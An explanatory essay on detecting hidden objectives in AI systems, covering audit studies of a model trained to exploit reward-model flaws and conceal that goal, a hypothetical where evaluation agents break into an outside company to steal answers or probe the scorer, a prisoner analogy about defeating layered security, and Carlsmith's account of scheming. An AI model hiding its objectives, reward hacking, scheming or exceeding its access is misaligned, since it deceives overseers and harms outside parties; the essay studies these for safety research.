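In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly whether access to a model's internals helps people discover its objective. They gave a language model an objective that it concealed. They first taught it about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model would add chocolate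 where it didn't belong. The model also exploited flaws that its training had described but never rewarded it for exploiting.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

The three successful teams could both look inside the model and search its training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much access to the weights helped by itself. The data helped a great deal because some of it described the flaws that the model exploited. Training data is evidence about a system's history rather than its mechanism, so the teams' success is weaker support for the mechanistic view than it first appears.

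The data was also unusually revealing, because the researchers had created the objective by writing documents about it. The CoinRun agent learned to run right from levels in which the coin was always on the right, and no document described that objective. An auditor could still have noticed the pattern in the levels, but only if they thought to look for it. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck may also have affected the results.

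A later study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), suggests that outside methods can work better than the fourth team's failure implies. The researchers trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One of the most effective ways to extract it was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This requires more control than an ordinary conversation allows, but no understanding of the network. Methods that examined the network's internal activity were also useful. The best approach seems to depend on how the model hides what it knows.

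### What the agents were after

A system's objectives can matter even after the harm has happened and everyone knows what the system did. Suppose many of the AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation work together to break into an outside company's computers, and investigators have a complete record of what the agents did.

The investigators would still want to know why. The agents may have been trying to steal the evaluation's answers or to find out how its scorer worked.

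Agents could break into the same system either to get the answers or to understand the scorer, but the two motives suggest different predictions. Agents that want the answers should lose interest in a system once the answers are somewhere else. Agents that want to understand how the scorer works might attack any system that could reveal this, including one that has never held any answers. Someone who knew only what the agents had done would have trouble deciding what to protect next.

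The investigators would therefore have good reason to ask what the agents were pursuing, and could look for clues in any messages or reasoning the agents had written. But the agents wouldn't need to contain an explicit objective function for the investigators to attribute a motive to them. For practical purposes, a behavioural objective would be enough if it let the investigators predict what the agents would attack next.

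### One hour of planning a day

Most capable systems may plan some of the time and follow habits the rest of the time. A commenter on Barnett's essay used an example of three prisoners to ask how dangerous such a mixture would be.

| Prisoner | How the prisoner spends the day |
|---|---|
| Alice | Does everything, including eating and making friends, only in so far as it helps her escape |
| Bob | Lives like Carol for 23 hours and works on escaping for one |
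| Carol | Reads, works and socialises, but would walk out if she found an open door |

Bob spends about 30 minutes of his hour watching the guards and exploring the prison when he can. He spends the other 30 sitting quietly in his cell before bed, thinking about how to break out.

Bob resembles Carol in most respects. But suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which works 90% of the time. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob can look for a way to make all five fail at once. The commenter concludes that Bob is nearly as great a risk as Alice, who will only find a good plan somewhat sooner. The risk depends on whether explicit planning towards a bad goal explains *some* significant part of the behaviour, even if not all of it.

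The example is a good argument that averages can mislead. Someone who watched Bob at random moments would mostly see him reading or talking to friends, and would mistake his most dangerous half-hour for rest. Knowing that he plans greatly improves the prediction. But the example assumes that Bob plans well enough to defeat all five layers. A prisoner who spent an hour a day on hopeless plans would be much closer to Carol, so we also need to know how effective the planning is.

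Carol's risk isn't always negligible either. If 100,000 prisoners like her each tested the security once, and the failures were independent, the chance that at least one would get out would be about 63%. An AI system with very many running copies could cause harm this way without planning anything.

Shah agreed that Bob was dangerous, but said that his own statement of the risk already covered Bob, because Bob has a goal that predicts his behaviour and can pursue it in new situations. This holds whether or not Bob is a mesa-optimizer all day.

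Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a similar range of systems. A system with clean goal-directedness, at one end, has a distinct goal and a separate, general ability to work out how to achieve it, so someone could replace the goal without changing the rest. Messy goal-directedness, at the other end, emerges from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb that each apply in particular situations. It may be impossible to say which parts of such a system are goals and which are abilities or beliefs.

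Carlsmith places people somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie just because they walked past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, though the same instincts would fail in another market. Carlsmith expects that AI systems at or somewhat above human level may also be fairly messy, because their resources are limited too. That wouldn't make them safe, since some people seek power very effectively despite being messy.

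Messiness matters more for scheming, by which Carlsmith means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer must behave well at least partly because it calculates that doing so is useful, and it must be ready to stop at the right time. A model that is helpful mostly out of habit doesn't need to make that calculation. Carlsmith therefore has some intuition that scheming requires cleaner goal-directedness than many other ways of doing well in training, though he doesn't insist on it.

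Carlsmith gives two other reasons why messiness might make scheming less likely. If a system's goals are mixed up with everything else, a small adjustment during training can't simply give it a new goal that all its abilities then serve. A messy schemer might also do worse at its training tasks. Carlsmith imagines an animal-rights advocate who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. The advocate might be as able as a colleague who loves the work, but his horror and compassion would interfere with it. Carlsmith acknowledges that many people perform well in jobs they dislike, so this disadvantage may be small.

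So a system that plans only a little can still be high-risk, but only if its planning is good enough to find a way round the safeguards and it can override its habits when the plan requires it. Bob meets both conditions. The CoinRun agent meets neither, though it would still be a problem if someone relied on it to fetch coins.

The dangerous systems may be easier to make safe if they do search. Hubinger suspected that all the models he worried about most did some kind of search, at least to the extent that people do. If so, researchers might be able to separate a model into parts, either by designing it that way or by using tools to find the parts after training. They could then look for the objective and check whether it was the one they wanted.

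Shah doubted that this would work for a system like Bob. If Bob's wish to escape is spread across many habits and desires, a tool that looks for an objective may return nothing or something misleading while he keeps planning.

However, a plan may be easier to find than an objective. In the Sokoban network, researchers could read and change the planned routes without first determining whether the network had an explicit objective. Similarly, a guard who found a map of the prison's blind spots under Bob's mattress would know enough to move him to another cell without knowing how much he wanted to leave.
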